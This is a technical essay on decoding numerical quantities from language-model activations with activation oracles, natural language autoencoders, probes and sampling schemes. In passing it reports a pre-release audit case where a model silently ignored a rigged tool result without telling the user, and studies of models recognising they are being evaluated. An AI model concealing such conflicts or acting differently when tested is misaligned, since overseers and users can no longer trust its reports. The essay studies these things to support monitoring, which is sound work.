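Rewarding exact matches had little effect, even on exact matches. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, training on A alone raised the average overlap only from 0.232 to 0.242. With the combined reward, accuracy on age fell from 0.49 to 0.27 over four rounds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rewards rarely emphasised details such as age.

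A reward for nearness would be an easy substitute for positive quantities. With y as the true value and ŷ as the decoder's answer, one option is

r = max(0, 1 − |log₂(ŷ/y)|)

For the hall with 112 people, an answer of 118 would earn a reward of 0.92, 100 would earn 0.84, and 200 would earn 0.16. Any answer at least twice or at most half the true value would earn zero. A circular quantity would need a reward based on the shorter distance around the circle.

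The examples matter as much as the reward. A probe can show which values an activation contains and how precisely, and the target answers can then match that precision. A data set might include rows like these:

| Activation | Question | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| "people" in "The hall held 112 people" | How many people were there? | 112 |
| Last token of a question about the time four hours after 13:00 | What time is the answer? | 17:00 |
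| A token 42 characters into a line of text | How many characters since the line break? | About 40 |
| "closed" in "The hall was closed" | How many people were there? | No number available |

The third target is approximate because the count that Gurnee and colleagues read from early layers was not exact, so requiring "42" would train the decoder to guess. The last row trains the decoder to sometimes withhold a number, which oracle training does not do.

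The values should cover several orders of magnitude in varied contexts, with some reserved for testing. The model should have to work out many of the quantities, which should not appear as numerals nearby. AObench has a task that asks for the numbers in an equation from the model's activations on that equation, but a decoder can solve it by recovering the text.

Training on numbers alone would probably damage a decoder's other abilities. In the UAV experiments, further training on facts alone raised a decoder's similarity score on facts from 0.143 to 0.366, but lowered its score on its original tasks, classification and summaries, from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on facts and the original tasks together gave 0.361 on facts and left the original tasks at 0.314.

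Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on narrow tasks. These oracles usually matched a linear probe but never significantly outperformed it. An oracle trained only to report prices might therefore take more compute than a price probe without performing better. To be worth training, it would have to transfer to quantities for which nobody has built a probe. A good test would be to train an oracle on prices, ages and counts, and then ask it for distances.

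## Reading a quantity from a natural language autoencoder

A researcher can ask an activation oracle how many people were in the hall, but can't ask a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The NLA's verbalizer is trained to produce text that helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation, so the chance that its output includes "112" depends on how much that number improves the reconstruction. Most numbers probably improve it only slightly.

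### The training loop

The verbalizer starts as a full copy of the target model, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of only the layers up to the one that supplies the activations. The reconstructor receives the verbalizer's text inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into a prediction of the original activation.

Training begins with a warm start on summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and saved the activation at the last token before each cut. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the text before each cut. The verbalizer then learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

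Claude's instructions were to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next, each in about 5 to 15 words. The verbalizer first learns from these summaries, so it starts out mentioning a figure when the figure helps predict the next few words. The paper's sample summary, for an article about sixteenth-century Korea, includes an exact date.

Reinforcement learning follows, and each round has four steps:

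1. Draw a batch of activations from a large collection of text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor predict the activation from each description. The smaller the squared error, the higher the description's reward.
4. Make the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that scored best for each activation, and train the reconstructor by ordinary regression to predict the true activations more closely.

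The loss that both models reduce is

L = E[‖h − ĥ(z)‖²]

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text, ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's prediction from that text, and E is the average over activations and texts. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. Like a probe's R², FVE is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the last.

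Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as FVE increased. To discourage this, the researchers also penalise the verbalizer for drifting from the way it wrote after the warm start. It therefore maximises

reward − β · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its probabilities for the next token have moved from their warm-start values, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, the warm start and this penalty are what keep the output in fluent English. The penalty does not make the English accurate. If "112" and "118" were equally likely after the warm start, writing the wrong one costs nothing extra. Learning to be exact even has a small price, because a verbalizer that was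 undecided between several figures must shift its probabilities to settle on the right one.

Before scoring, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1. The squared error between two such vectors depends only on the angle θ between them:

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

The reward therefore runs from 0 for a perfect match, through −2 for a vector at right angles, to −4 for one pointing the opposite way, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues note. The reconstructor's target, like the verbalizer's input, leaves out the activation's length, which *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes as discarding magnitude. If an intensity affected only the length, guessing it correctly would not raise the verbalizer's reward.

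### Why a coarse word earns nearly the full reward

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a quantity moves the activation along a straight line, in proportion to its value, and independently of everything else the activation contains. Suppose also that its values are spread evenly over a range of length R, which gives them a variance of R²/12. The verbalizer names one of k equal bins, and the reconstructor assumes the middle of that bin. The values within a bin are spread evenly over a length of R/k, so the variance that remains is

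(R/k)²/12 = (1/k²) · R²/12

Naming one of four bins captures 15/16 of the variance, or about 94 per cent. If a model represents attendance on a logarithmic scale, and attendances run from 10 to 100,000, the four bins are tens, hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands. A verbalizer that writes "hundreds of people" for the hall with 112 is therefore using a vocabulary that captures about 94 per cent of the variance that attendance contributes to the activations.

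For a circular quantity, suppose that the values are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that the verbalizer names one of k equal arcs. The reconstructor's best guess is the average of all the points on the arc. This lies in the direction of the arc's midpoint, at a distance of sin(π/k)/(π/k) from the centre, with angles in radians. The share of the variance that remains is

1 − (sin(π/k)/(π/k))²

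| Equal bins or arcs | Variance left on a line | Variance left on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 19% |
| 7 | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| 12 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 24 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Training rewards the verbalizer somewhat more for being precise about circular quantities. Dividing the day into night, morning, afternoon and evening leaves 19 per cent of the variance unexplained, and naming the hour explains nearly all of the remainder.

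However, these are shares of the quantity's own variance, and an activation also reflects topic, language, format, grammar and the likely next words. Suppose that attendance accounts for 0.5 per cent of the total variance. Naming one of four bins then raises FVE by about 0.47 percentage points. Giving the exact number adds only about 0.03 more, enough to move FVE from 0.7000 to 0.7003. For a quantity on a circle, going from four bins to the exact value adds about 0.09 points. An NLA with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 points unexplained, so training has much larger errors to correct first.

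A gain this small is also hard to learn from. Descriptions of the same activation differ in many ways at once, and a better figure in one of them will rarely decide which scores highest. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues actually applied a logarithm to the error when they rewarded the verbalizer, which makes a gain count in proportion to the error that remains. At an FVE of 0.7, the extra precision on a line would reduce that error by about a tenth of one per cent.)

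Coarse words also help when the activation leaves the attendance uncertain, say with a standard deviation of s. If the verbalizer gives the range of plausible values, the reconstructor can use the middle, and the average squared error is s². If the verbalizer instead gives one figure picked at random from that range, the average squared error is about 2s², because the figure's own error adds to the uncertainty about the true value. A central round number such as "about 100" works as well as the range.

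An NLA can still produce exact-looking figures. The verbalizer can write "112", which is shorter than "hundreds of people". But the reward for getting the later digits right is small, because the reconstructor would do almost as well with "118". A three-digit figure in an NLA's output may therefore be reliable only in its order of magnitude or first digit. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes the related point that the loss never compares a description with an alternative that is nearly right.

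The assumption that numbers lie on a straight line is the most likely to fail. If a model stores each digit on its own circle, as Levy and Geva argue, and the three circles for 112 are the same size, then naming the hundreds digit captures only a third of the number's variance. The verbalizer would have to name the tens and units digits to capture the other two thirds, one third each. Precision would also matter more than it does on a straight line if numbers lay on a curve that winds through several dimensions, like the one Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts.

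The figure of 0.5 per cent is also arbitrary, and the true share will vary with the token. A researcher can estimate it by changing only the number in each of a set of texts and comparing the resulting variance with the variance across ordinary texts. The share is probably largest where the model is about to write the number.

### Themes, details and the number 491

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked how often an NLA's claims about a text are true. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents, and Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the claims it could check and judged whether each was true. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names and other details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention. A similar error with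 a number might be the wrong year in the right century, but the researchers did not score numbers separately.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while FVE rose. This pattern would be expected if details contribute little to the reconstruction, but it does not prove that explanation.

The researchers also looked for signs that a claim is reliable. When they deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so a figure that appears at eight of the last ten tokens deserves more trust than one that appears once. Using repetition to check a number requires a control text with a different value, because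 a decoder can also repeat a number it tends to produce regardless of the text, as the activation oracle did on arithmetic.

In one case from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer instead of the tool's result.

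The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature affects an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's result.

Here the NLA helped to separate 491 from 492, a difference of about 0.2 per cent, which is far finer than four bins. The number was central to what the model was doing, so it may well have made up an unusually large part of the activation. The features in the graph also responded to the final digits, and if the model stores numbers digit by digit, its representations of 491 and 492 need not be close together. The case is therefore better evidence that an NLA can identify a numeral than that it can read a magnitude. It is also a single example, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the output for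 its themes rather than for individual claims.

Their study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, comes closer to measuring an intensity. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 indicated awareness. Steering Opus 4.6 towards awareness with a vector for this concept raised the share of aware transcripts on all six evaluations they tried. In a separate analysis, increasing the strength of steering away from awareness steadily lowered the share on the three evaluations where it was high to begin with.

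So how often an NLA mentions a concept can track the concept's strength. The researchers warn that this rate is not calibrated, so a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being tested. They recommend using it only to compare conditions. The rate comes from counting descriptions over many tokens, so no single description has to express a degree.

They name two further limits that matter for quantities. An NLA describes what an activation contains but cannot reveal the geometry of the representation, so its output would not show whether a model arranges the hours of the day in a ring. Some information may also be in a form that no verbalizer can put into words, though it is unclear how common this is.

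### Numbers in mathematics problems

The most detailed test of NLAs on numbers is Hu and Greenblatt's *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026). They used the publicly released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and about 900 competition problems for school pupils. Each model saw ten worked examples and five copies of the problem, and had to answer without writing out any steps. The NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer, taken about two-thirds of the way through the network. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description five times, and the median was the final grade.

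A description "mentioned" the model's answer if the number appeared anywhere in it. It "singled out" the answer if a reader could tell from it, with reasonable confidence, which number the model would give. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45.

| Model and type of answer | Mentioned | Singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, correct answers | 84% | 42% |
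| Llama, correct answers | 78% | 44% |
| Gemma, wrong answers | 47% | 0% |
| Llama, wrong answers | 38% | 10% |

On the full set, Gemma's NLA singled out only 22 per cent of the correct answers and 3 per cent of the wrong ones. Qwen's NLA did far worse than the other two.

Many descriptions listed several candidate answers. One problem asked how many bottles of water a group of 12 scouts and 3 leaders needs at 3 bottles each. Gemma answered 45, and the description contained "45" three times, along with "153", "49" and "1". Only 49 is close to the answer Gemma gave, so the list does not look like a reading of approximate size. For the number of diagonals in an octagon, which is 20, the candidates were 20, 24 and 28. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the octagon list could reflect a state that determines only the first digit, but it could equally reflect a rough magnitude.

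Another problem was how many cans of soup at 24 cents each John could buy for a dollar. All three models answered 4, and all three descriptions included a 4. The descriptions were less accurate about the price. Gemma's showed a dollar divided by 25 cents, and Llama's showed 166 divided by 4. Qwen's included the number 24, but showed it divided by 5.

The higher scores for correct answers have at least two explanations. A model that answers correctly may represent the answer more clearly in its activations. Alternatively, the verbalizer may recover the problem and work out the answer itself, which would produce the correct number more often than the model's wrong answer. In about a quarter of the cases where Gemma was wrong, its NLA's description contained the correct answer.

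Gemma may not yet have computed some of the answers at the layer the NLA read. Hu and Greenblatt trained linear probes to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. The probes were right about 80 per cent of the time at the last layer, but at the NLA's layer they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35 per cent of the time. If the first digit was absent at that layer, the verbalizer's failure to single out the answer is little evidence that it is faulty.

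That result fits poorly with the 84 per cent of correct answers that Gemma's NLA mentioned on the easy problems. The verbalizer may have worked out those answers from the problem, or the activations may have held them in a form that a linear probe could not read. The researchers also call the probe results tentative because they had little data. A probe with thousands of weights and fewer than 900 examples can easily miss information in the activations. Several thousand simpler problems would test the probe more fairly.

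Two further experiments suggest that the verbalizer's own inferences are a concern. Hu and Greenblatt gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problem statements and some sample descriptions, but no activations, and had it invent new descriptions. The reconstructor did as well with the best of ten invented descriptions as with the real one, though it usually did worse with a single invented description. They also gave an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B the activations over the problem text. The oracle wrote convincing solutions just as often for problems that the model got badly wrong.

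They then changed only the price in the soup problem, which changes how many cans John can buy. For each version, they compared the NLA's reconstruction with a constant prediction, the average direction of the activations over all the versions. The constant was closer to the actual activation for all three NLAs. Gemma's reconstructions clearly changed with the price, Llama's changed a little, and Qwen's barely changed.

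The constant was also a better guess than the reconstructions of Qwen's NLA across different mathematics problems. Yet the model card for its verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, reports an FVE of 0.752 on the training mixture of web text and chatbot conversations. Both results can be correct, because FVE divides the error by the variance of the activations across the test texts. Web pages and conversations differ greatly in topic, language and format, and an NLA can raise its FVE by describing those differences. Activations differ much less among mathematics problems, so an error of the same size can exceed the variance, which makes FVE negative. An NLA's FVE on a broad mixture of text is therefore almost no guide to whether it can read a price.

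Reconstructions that lose to a constant may still contain information about the number. If they are all off in the same direction, they can follow the price closely and still be farther from the true activations than the average is. A follow-up calculation on the 123 easiest problems found that a single offset explained much of Qwen's error. After this offset was corrected, more than three-quarters of Qwen's reconstructions beat the constant. This result concerned differences between problems, not changes in the price. To test a quantity, a researcher can prepare texts that differ only in the number, subtract the average reconstruction from each reconstruction and the average activation from each activation, and check whether the remainders move together as the number changes.

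### Age, historical period and longer training

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on two graded quantities that the text does not state: the age of a blog's author and the period in which a book passage was written. They removed texts that directly revealed the answer, so the verbalizer could not succeed by copying a numeral. The NLAs read activations from Qwen3-8B, mostly at layer 24, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged which age or period the descriptions implied.

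Qwen3-8B guessed both age and period more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the original text, under almost all of the 32 question wordings tested. The NLA therefore brought out information about these attributes that the model did not use well when asked directly.

The scoring was coarse, however. Each quantity had only three bins:

| Quantity | Texts | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Author's age | 901 blog posts | 10–19, 20–29, 30 and over |
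| Historical period | 996 book excerpts | 1700–1780, 1780–1860, 1860–1920 |

For a passage from 1785, a guess of 1855 would count as correct but a guess of 1775 would not. An NLA that could only distinguish early, middle and late would therefore get a perfect score. Knowing which of three equal bins an evenly spread value falls in accounts for 89 per cent of its variance. The results show that NLAs can convey a rough position on a scale, but not whether they can convey it more precisely.

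All of the scores rose steeply during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400 rounds, the scores for historical period and for a set of mathematics problems fell even though the reconstruction reward kept improving, while the score for age stayed roughly flat. The mathematics score is less relevant to reading numbers because it measured whether a description contained a plausible method of solution.

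Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces information that contributes little to the reconstruction with information that contributes more. This agrees with the bin calculation, although they did not measure how much of the variance the historical period accounts for. They suspect that the activations contain little information about age, because even Opus 4.8 was much worse at judging age from the text than at judging the period. Anyone who wants to read a quantity with an NLA should probably choose the training checkpoint by testing it on known values, since the one with the highest FVE may not be the best.

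In another version, the researchers gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at the same token, while the reconstructor still predicted only layer 24. This NLA was better at naming a concept that they had injected at layer 12, and did about as well as the original or better on the other tests. Reading several layers could also help with numbers, because a value may be readable at one depth and not at another, as with the calendar questions of Feucht and colleagues. But the verbalizer would still get no reward for mentioning a value that exists only at another layer, unless mentioning it helps to predict layer 24.

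Another version also received a weighted combination of the activations at all earlier tokens. It clearly improved the score only for historical period, perhaps because the signs of a period are scattered through a passage. It did not improve the score for age.

Giving the verbalizer 12 consecutive activations separately also helped with historical period, but it led to more copying. The verbalizer's longest verbatim quotation from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the original NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this NLA. Quoting nearby text is therefore evidently an effective way to increase the reward. If an NLA of this kind outputs "112" and that number appears a few tokens earlier, text inversion is the most likely explanation.

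The last change addressed false claims directly. For 50 extra rounds at the end of training, Opus 4.8 read each description alongside the text and four short continuations the model had written, then scored the description's accuracy from 1 to 9. This score became part of the reward. The claims about the text became much more accurate, but the NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts.

When the researchers used a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly because they became vague. One text was a notice about a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize. Descriptions from the original NLA located the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. Those from the NLA trained with the accuracy reward mentioned only a "likely university setting".

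A reward of this kind could have the same effect on numbers. The judge's instructions give almost no credit for vague statements but penalize wrong details heavily, even close ones, so an uncertain verbalizer is safer leaving the figure out. Rewarding close answers would help here, as it would for an oracle. The four continuations would also let the judge check a number the model has computed but not yet written, if the number appears within the next 40 tokens.

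## Turning the decoder's words into an estimate

To compare a decoder with a probe, a researcher has to turn the decoder's text into a number. Different methods can give different numbers for the same activation, because the decoder's probabilities may contain information that its written answer does not.

### Reading a single answer

The method that uses the least compute is to generate one answer per activation, choosing the decoder's most likely token at each step (greedy decoding), and extract the number from the text. This doesn't measure the decoder's uncertainty.

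The extraction can easily go wrong. "The hall seats 300, and about 112 people came" contains two numbers. "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" are the same value, but a simple program will probably find only the first. "Between 100 and 120" could count as 110, as 100 or as no answer at all. The researcher should decide how to handle such cases before looking at the answers, and should report how many answers contained no usable number. Otherwise, a decoder that gives a figure only in easy cases would look better than one that always gives a figure.

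Asking for "a whole number only" helps, but ordinary language models do not reliably comply. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) trained two of them to predict how much memory a program uses, sampled 128 answers per program and took the median. The models often wrote units, other text or malformed scientific notation. Their predictions had rank correlations of about 0.17 and 0.15 with the true values, compared with about 0.90 for the paper's main model, which could output only valid numbers. The main model also had a different architecture and special tokens for digits, so the output format explains only part of the gap.

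Language models also produce some numbers much more often than others. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that when models recommended how to divide an investment portfolio without searching the web, 89 to 100 per cent of their percentages were multiples of 5, compared with the 20 per cent expected from an even spread. But when asked for a random number, instruction-tuned models almost never choose a multiple of 10, according to Ansari (2026) in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. One version of Gemma 3, asked for a number from 1 to 30 and made to start its reply with "Answer:", put practically all its probability on 17. No single correction for rounding will therefore work for every question, so the researcher has to measure which numbers the decoder favours under the exact wording of the experiment.

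### Sampling many answers

The decoder can choose each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called the temperature controls how varied the answers are. Sampling twenty answers takes about twenty times as much compute as generating one, but it shows how much the answers vary.

The best way to combine the decoder's answers depends on how the researcher will score the result. Song and Bahri (2025) explain in *Decoding-based Regression* that the mean is best for squared error, the median for absolute error and the most frequent answer for exact matches, if the model's distribution is correct. They also warn that a model can occasionally produce an enormous outlier, because a mistake in one token can drastically change a number's size. If nineteen answers are "112" and one is "1120000", the mean is 56,106. Averaging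 the logarithms and converting back gives about 178, and the median is still 112.

It's worth plotting the samples before combining them. If half the answers are near 112 and half near 300, the decoder may be alternating between the attendance and the number of seats, and an average of about 206 would match neither.

In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for the whole number it produced, not for each token separately. This made its predictions more precise and its sampling more efficient. They tested the method on ordinary prediction tasks, but it could also suit a decoder.

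### Averaging hours

Circular quantities need a different average. Suppose that a decoder gives twenty answers to a question about the hour: eight are "23", six are "0" and six are "1". The ordinary mean is

(8 × 23 + 6 × 0 + 6 × 1) / 20 = 9.5

This is half past nine in the morning, although every answer is within an hour of midnight. The solution is to convert each hour to an angle, as for the circular probe, and average the cosines and sines:

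C = (1/N) Σᵢ cos θᵢ

S = (1/N) Σᵢ sin θᵢ

The mean angle is atan2(S, C). Here the angles are 345°, 0° and 15°, so C is 0.976 and S is −0.026. The mean angle is −1.5°, or 358.5°, which corresponds to 23.9 hours, about six minutes before midnight.

The same two averages also measure the spread. Their combined length is

R = √(C² + S²)

R is 1 when all the answers agree and close to 0 when they are scattered around the clock. The circular standard deviation, in radians, is

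σ = √(−2 ln R)

In this example, R is 0.976 and σ is 0.218 radians (12.5°, or 50 minutes), so the researcher can report 23:54 ± 50 minutes. The ordinary standard deviation of the same twenty figures is about 11 hours.

Dividing 50 minutes by √20 gives a standard error of about 11 minutes. This measures how precisely the twenty samples estimate the decoder's average answer. It shrinks with more samples even if the decoder is always three hours off. The 50-minute standard deviation also measures only how much the answers vary. Before treating it as the likely error, the researcher should check, on activations with known hours, how often the true time falls within 50 minutes of the average answer.

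Some sets of answers have no useful average. If ten answers are "5" and ten are "17", R is zero and the mean angle is undefined, so it is sensible to report that the decoder gave two times twelve hours apart.

### Scoring a grid of values

A researcher can also obtain an estimate without letting the decoder write anything. The method is to list candidate values, supply each one as the answer, and calculate how probable the decoder finds it. Ansari used this method to study random numbers, with the formula

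P(n) = Σ over spellings of n [ P(first token) × P(second token) × … × P(stop) ]

The last factor is the probability that the model stops after the number, which matters a great deal in models that write one digit per token. Suppose a decoder begins its answer with "1" with probability 0.9 and then stops with probability 0.02. The complete answer "1" has a probability of 0.018. If the next two digits are "1" with probability 0.6 and "2" with probability 0.5, and the decoder then stops with probability 0.95, the complete answer "112" has a probability of about 0.26. Without the stop factor, "1" would score 0.9 and "112" only 0.27.

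Summing over spellings keeps the estimate from missing a number whose probability is split among several spellings. If a decoder gives "15" a probability of 0.35, "twelve" 0.30 and "12" 0.25, its most likely single answer is "15", although the two spellings of 12 total 0.55. Ansari added the scores for each numeral with and without a space before it, since many tokenizers treat these as different tokens. For a decoder that tends to answer in full sentences, the sum would also need to include number words.

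Dividing each P(n) by the total for all candidates gives a distribution, from which the researcher can calculate a mean, median or circular mean. The researcher should also report the total. In one of Ansari's tests, Qwen3-0.6B gave the valid answers from 1 to 30 a combined probability of only about 15 per cent. When the total is very small, the distribution describes answers that the decoder would hardly ever give.

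Scoring every integer from 1 to 100 in two spellings takes at most 200 short runs of the model and has no sampling error. For attendances between 10 and 100,000, scoring every integer would be too expensive. A grid of 41 values, each about 26 per cent larger than the last, covers the same range. But a decoder assigns probability to strings, and one that would write "112" need not consider "100" or "126" likely. Common numerals such as "100" may also win through habit. To reduce this effect, the researcher can subtract each candidate's usual score:

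adjusted score(n) = log P(n | h) − average of log P(n | h′)

where h is the activation of interest and the average covers activations h′ from other texts. A numeral that the decoder favours regardless of the activation then loses its advantage.

A natural language autoencoder can't be asked questions, but its reconstructor can score candidate descriptions. The researcher writes several descriptions that differ only in the number and chooses the one whose reconstruction is closest to the activation. This is a near-miss test, which compares the true description with one that differs in a single detail, and current evidence suggests that it works poorly. Denamganaï found that the true description scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but better than a version with one false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time. The second result came from 35 pairs and has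 a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected by chance. Two descriptions that differ only in whether they say "112" or "118" would probably be at least as hard to tell apart.

### Asking for a comparison or a band

A question like "Were there more than 100 people?" is closer to the yes-or-no questions in an oracle's training than a request for a figure is. Each question needs only one run of the decoder. Repeated halving can find one value on the 41-point grid with six questions, but one early wrong answer sends the search to the wrong part of the grid. Asking about every threshold takes more runs but is safer, because the researcher can look for the point where the answers change from yes to no.

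The decoder may still prefer "No" whatever the threshold. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) avoids a yes-or-no question by asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". The researchers compared the oracle's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) for the two words, repeated the question with the options reversed, and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the last option. The same method would work for "More or fewer than 100 people?"

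In a band question, the researcher offers the decoder a few ranges, such as tens, hundreds and thousands, and scores the label for each. This needs very few runs and suits a decoder that can read only rough size. However, close values such as 98 and 102 can fall in different bands, while values as far apart as 102 and 980 can share one. If the decoder splits its probability almost evenly between tens and hundreds, it is reasonable to infer a value near 100, though the split could also mean that the decoder is uncertain.

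For intensities, which have no natural unit, the researcher can inject two activations into the decoder and ask which has more of the concept. Many such comparisons produce a ranking. Including activations from texts that human readers have rated would place the ranking on a scale.

### Which confidence scores to trust

Torrielli and colleagues were the first to study confidence in activation oracles. They used the secret-word task, with 20 versions of each target model, each with a different word. Combining the 20 words with 100 prompts and three wordings of the question gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The four oracles read activations from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

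The researchers compared five ways to measure the oracle's confidence in its answer. Forced choice scores all 20 candidate words and uses the top word's share of the total probability. The agreement method samples 20 answers and uses the share that match the most frequent one. A third method uses the probability of the answer word in a single greedy answer. The other two ask the oracle how confident it is. In one, the oracle writes a number from 0 to 100. In the other, the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each of five labels, from "very low" to "very high".

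The table gives the range over the four oracles. Separation is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if answers with 80 per cent confidence are right 60 per cent of the time, their gap is 0.20.

| Method | Correct answers | Separation | Calibration error |
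|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice among 20 words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement over 20 samples, temperature 1.0 | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Written number, 0–100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

Forced choice was the most accurate method on every oracle and the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Among the half of its answers with the highest confidence, at least nine in ten were correct. The gain came mostly from excluding irrelevant words. Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates, and were words such as "secret" or "password", or sometimes blank. In 32 to 48 per cent of these cases, forced choice found the right word from the same activation, so the oracles had extracted more information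 than their written answers contained.

Agreement was the most dependable method for free text because its worst calibration error was the smallest. The best temperature differed between oracles. Torrielli and colleagues chose it by matching average agreement to accuracy on words with known answers, and five words were enough. Ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty. According to Torrielli and colleagues, Bauer and colleagues also use agreement to reduce invented details, keeping only answers that recur often enough across samples.

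The written numbers were useless on every oracle. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B's on average wrote higher numbers for wrong answers than for correct ones. The scored labels did better because the probability of "very high" tended to be higher for correct answers, even though it was nearly always the most likely label. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the failure of the written numbers to overconfidence that oracles inherit from chat models.

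The study did not test numbers, so applying its results to quantities is an inference. Its warning about written confidence probably still applies, since the habit has little to do with secret words. It is less certain that forced choice would work as well, because the study used only 20 candidates and always included the right one, whereas a researcher looking for a price may have to search thousands of values. Forced choice also picks a value even when the candidates omit the true one or the activation contains no price.

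Agreement also needs a different definition for numbers. In the clock example, the most frequent answer has an agreement of only 40 per cent, because the method counts "23" and "0" as different words, though they are an hour apart. A better measure is the share of answers within a chosen distance of the estimate, or the standard deviation of the answers. The researcher could then choose the temperature at which the spread matches the actual errors on a few known values. High agreement does not rule out text inversion, because a price often appears in the target model's text, whereas the secret words never did.

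### When a model rates its own state

A model can also rate its own internal state, without a second model. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this in *Don't Ask* on eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations, and after every turn the researchers asked it for ratings from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was "right now". They compared the ratings with linear probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

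They did not use the digit the model would write. They calculated an average weighted by probability:

r = Σᵢ i · p(i), for i from 0 to 9

where p(i) is the probability of digit i. The most likely digit took only a few values, while this average preserved small changes in probability. For wellbeing, its correlation with the probe was 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the most likely digit and 0.31 for a sampled one. A researcher who asks a decoder to rate an intensity should probably use the same calculation.

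Adding a concept's probe direction to the activations moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept. On average, the rating differed by 0.9 to 2.1 points between pushing down and pushing up. The ratings therefore depend partly on the internal state, but they are not specific to the concept being rated. The rating was more strongly associated with its own concept's probe than with the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

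Asking a question also changed the model's state. Compared with the start of an ordinary reply, a typical probe score shifted by 3.1 standard deviations after a rating question, and by just as much after a neutral question about the length of the previous response. Where probe scores and ratings had a significant positive association, the probe explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in ratings when the researchers read it after the question and 2.0 per cent when they read it before.

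Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested whether a model can compare injection strengths. They added a concept vector to Llama 3.1 8B's activations at two sentences, with different strengths, and asked the model which sentence had the stronger "injected thought". They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so a preference for one position could not produce a good score. With injection at layer 3, the model was right 83 per cent of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, and less often for 3 and 5. The size of the gap was not the only factor, since accuracy was 73 per cent for strengths of 2 and 6, which are as far apart as 3 and 7. With injection at layer 15 or later, accuracy was no better than chance.

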